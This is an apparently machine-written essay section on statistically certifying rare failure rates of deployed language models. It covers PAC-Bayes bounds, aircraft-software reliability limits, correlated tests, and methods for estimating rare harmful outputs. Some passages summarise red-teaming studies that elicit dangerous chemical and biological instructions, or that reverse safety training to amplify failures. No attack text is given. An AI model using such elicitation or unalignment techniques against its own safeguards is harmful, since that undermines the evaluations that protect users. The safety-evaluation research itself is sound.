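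Many PAC-Bayes bounds come from one general theorem, in which any convex function can measure the gap between observed and true rates. Foong and colleagues also proved that no choice of function gives a tighter bound than the kl inequality with $\ln(1/\delta)$. This limit is modestly above the binomial bound on the example log and further above it in small samples. With 3 errors in 30 cases, the binomial bound is 23.9%, the limit for the general theorem is 28.2% and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 36.1%.

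Researchers have since published much tighter PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks, but the tightest generally use part of the data to build the prior. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is close to an ordinary test, because the remaining data is used to certify a posterior that hardly differs from the prior. The resulting bounds are usually close to what testing the prior on that remaining data would give, and tighter test bounds are available.

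Picard-Weibel and colleagues also explain why the prior matters so much. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on candidates at each level of observed risk. To certify a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from a log of a million interactions, a company needs a chosen system with no observed failures and a divergence of at most 7.0. The prior must therefore have given that system a probability of at least 1 in 1,100. This is easy when the company is choosing from a short list of prompts but very hard when it is adjusting millions of model weights.

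PAC-Bayes is more useful when labels are scarce, as in the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, or when a company has already used its whole log to choose a system and must decide whether to keep it before more data arrive. A company that can wait can collect fresh interactions from the deployed system, and the example company could collect 300,000 in three weeks. A company that splits an existing log instead should keep each user's interactions on the same side, since one person's repeated jailbreak could otherwise appear on both.

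### Limits from software reliability

Engineers who certified aircraft software had the same problem. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

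They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

AI services can collect data much faster because so many copies run at once. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion messages takes 3 billion failure-free messages, or 1.2 days of ChatGPT's traffic. But checking that many messages at a minute each would take 50 million hours. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program. The evidence also comes only after users have received the answers, whereas an aircraft maker wants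 it before the first flight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit with Bayesian methods. Suppose an observer starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it survives for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a million interactions without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of failing within the next million. To conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, an observer must start out believing something close to that.

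That belief could come from other evidence, such as the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and the observer knows nothing else, its expected chance of succeeding again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is 92%, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion. Testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, increasing the mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 units took nearly twelve times as much total testing.

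#### Dropping independent tests

These calculations treat failures as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each result can depend on the one before. Let $x$ be the system's failure rate and $c$ the probability that another failure directly follows a failure. The probability of $n$ results without a failure is

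$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-c)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Failures are independent when $c=x$. As $c$ rises, they come in longer but rarer runs, so a log is more likely to miss them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 600,000 failure-free interactions if $c$ is 0.5, 3 million if it is 0.9 and 30 million if it is 0.99. If $c$ is 1, the system either always fails or never does, and no number of successes is enough to rule out that rate.

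Assessors can't estimate $c$ from a log without failures, because no result in it follows a failure. Salako and Zhao therefore ask assessors how likely they think it is that results are correlated, then compute the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails 5 times per million interactions and otherwise expects 100 failures per million. The remaining 10% includes a 1% probability that the system is bad and its interactions either all succeed or all fail ($c=1$). After 100,000 successes, confidence in the good system rises to 98%. After a million, it falls to 38%, because the good system has only a 0.7% chance of producing a million successes in a row, while the perfectly correlated system would almost always do so. An assessor who assumed independence would be nearly certain by then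 that the system was good.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found this effect in assessments of nuclear plant safety and autonomous vehicles. Successful tests eventually reduce the assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. In some scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. In the example above, one isolated failure would rule out the perfectly correlated system, which couldn't succeed again after failing.

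### Estimating rare rates without waiting for failures

A company can give a language model the same request thousands of times, which it can't do with its users. With access to the model's internals, it can also calculate the probability of any given response. Researchers have used both methods to estimate failure rates far lower than one divided by the number of responses they sampled.

#### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

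Jones and colleagues start with a set of 100 to 1,000 test queries and measure each one's elicitation probability $p$. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests a straight line for the riskiest queries:

$$\ln\frac1n=a\psi+b,$$

where $1/n$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

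Suppose the elicitation probability $p$ is one in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by 2/3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest query in 100,000 would fail 1.7% of the time, and the riskiest in a million 6.5%.

The researchers tested the method on queries that another model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a 95% certificate may be too low at most 5% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, and those forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

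The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates and assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

#### Sampling from an altered model

Most of the sampling methods from 2026 address a narrower question, namely how often a model fails on one given prompt. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. If $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ under the original and altered models, the estimate from $m$ responses is

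$$\hat\mu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered model by adjusting the original's weights to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The paper tests the method on over 300 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For one family of events, with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is included.

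The weights $p/q$ can be heavy-tailed, like the audit weights discussed earlier. If the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original produces, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. The sampled responses can't show that this kind of failure is missing, so the method gives an estimate without a guarantee.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, gradually steered responses towards rare outcomes without training an altered model. They repeatedly cut a response at some point, regenerated the rest and accepted or rejected the change. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read, and used resampling to attach confidence intervals. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no examples of events with verified probabilities below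 about $10^{-5}$.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take a model from before and after safety training, reverse the change that training made to the token probabilities, and continue past the original model until failures are common. They choose the strength of the reversal with a scan that needs no labels, then label about 1,000 responses at that strength. From the token probabilities of the failures, they calculate how quickly the failure rate falls as the reversal weakens. They then extrapolate back to the trained model, assuming that the rate keeps falling at the same pace. In one example, they sampled 1,024 responses to a coding prompt at the chosen strength and found 124 that compared secret tokens insecurely.

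#### Splitting and searching

Splitting methods concentrate sampling on responses that seem to be heading towards failure. Liu and colleagues pause the model at several points while it writes, group the unfinished responses by how likely they look to end in failure, and copy those in the rare groups. Each copy gets a share of the original's weight, so the total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average for any grouping, although a bad grouping makes it noisier. The method needs no training and samples only from the original model. Its error becomes approximately normal as the number of responses grows, but this doesn't give a certificate for a finite sample.

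Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to random inputs instead of random outputs to estimate the chance that an input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They break this into steps, so a probability of $10^{-8}$ could become eight steps of 1 in 10 each. They take these steps among the model's internal activations, using a fitted approximation of how activations vary across inputs, and errors in that approximation can bias the estimate. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, their method was usually better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but a rival that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more.

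Nazeri and colleagues give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one prompt, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. They search the tree of possible responses, steering towards harmful branches, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The true probability of a harmful response can't be lower than this total, even if the steering works badly, provided the classifier labels responses correctly. The total can therefore show that a claimed failure rate for that prompt is too low.

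| Method | Inputs covered | Range tested | Reported accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries distributed like the test set | Up to 1,000 times as many queries | 72% of worst-query forecasts within a factor of 10 | Estimate |
| Yang and colleagues | One prompt | Down to $10^{-9}$ | Typically 95% of estimates within a factor of 16, for events below $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2 | Estimate |
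| Reichherzer and colleagues | A given prompt | Down to about $10^{-5}$ | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 | Estimate |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs from a chosen distribution | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ | Depends on the penalty for underestimates | Estimate |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Very small probabilities | Never above the true probability | Guaranteed lower bound |

#### From one prompt to a whole log

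The failure rate in a log is an average over requests, so a company that uses a single-prompt method has to repeat it on a sample of requests. How well this works depends on how the risk is spread across requests. If every request has the same failure probability of 10 per million, an accurate estimate for one request gives the overall rate. But the same overall rate could come from 1 request in 50,000 that fails half the time. A sample of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including such a request, so the company would usually conclude that the system almost never fails.

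Suppose 1 request in 100,000 always produces a failure and the others never do. Even with a perfect estimate of each sampled request's risk, the company would have to sample about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of including a dangerous one. A certificate from these methods therefore needs as many requests as a plain failure count does, unless the company assumes something about how risk varies between requests. Jones and colleagues make such an assumption when they fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries.
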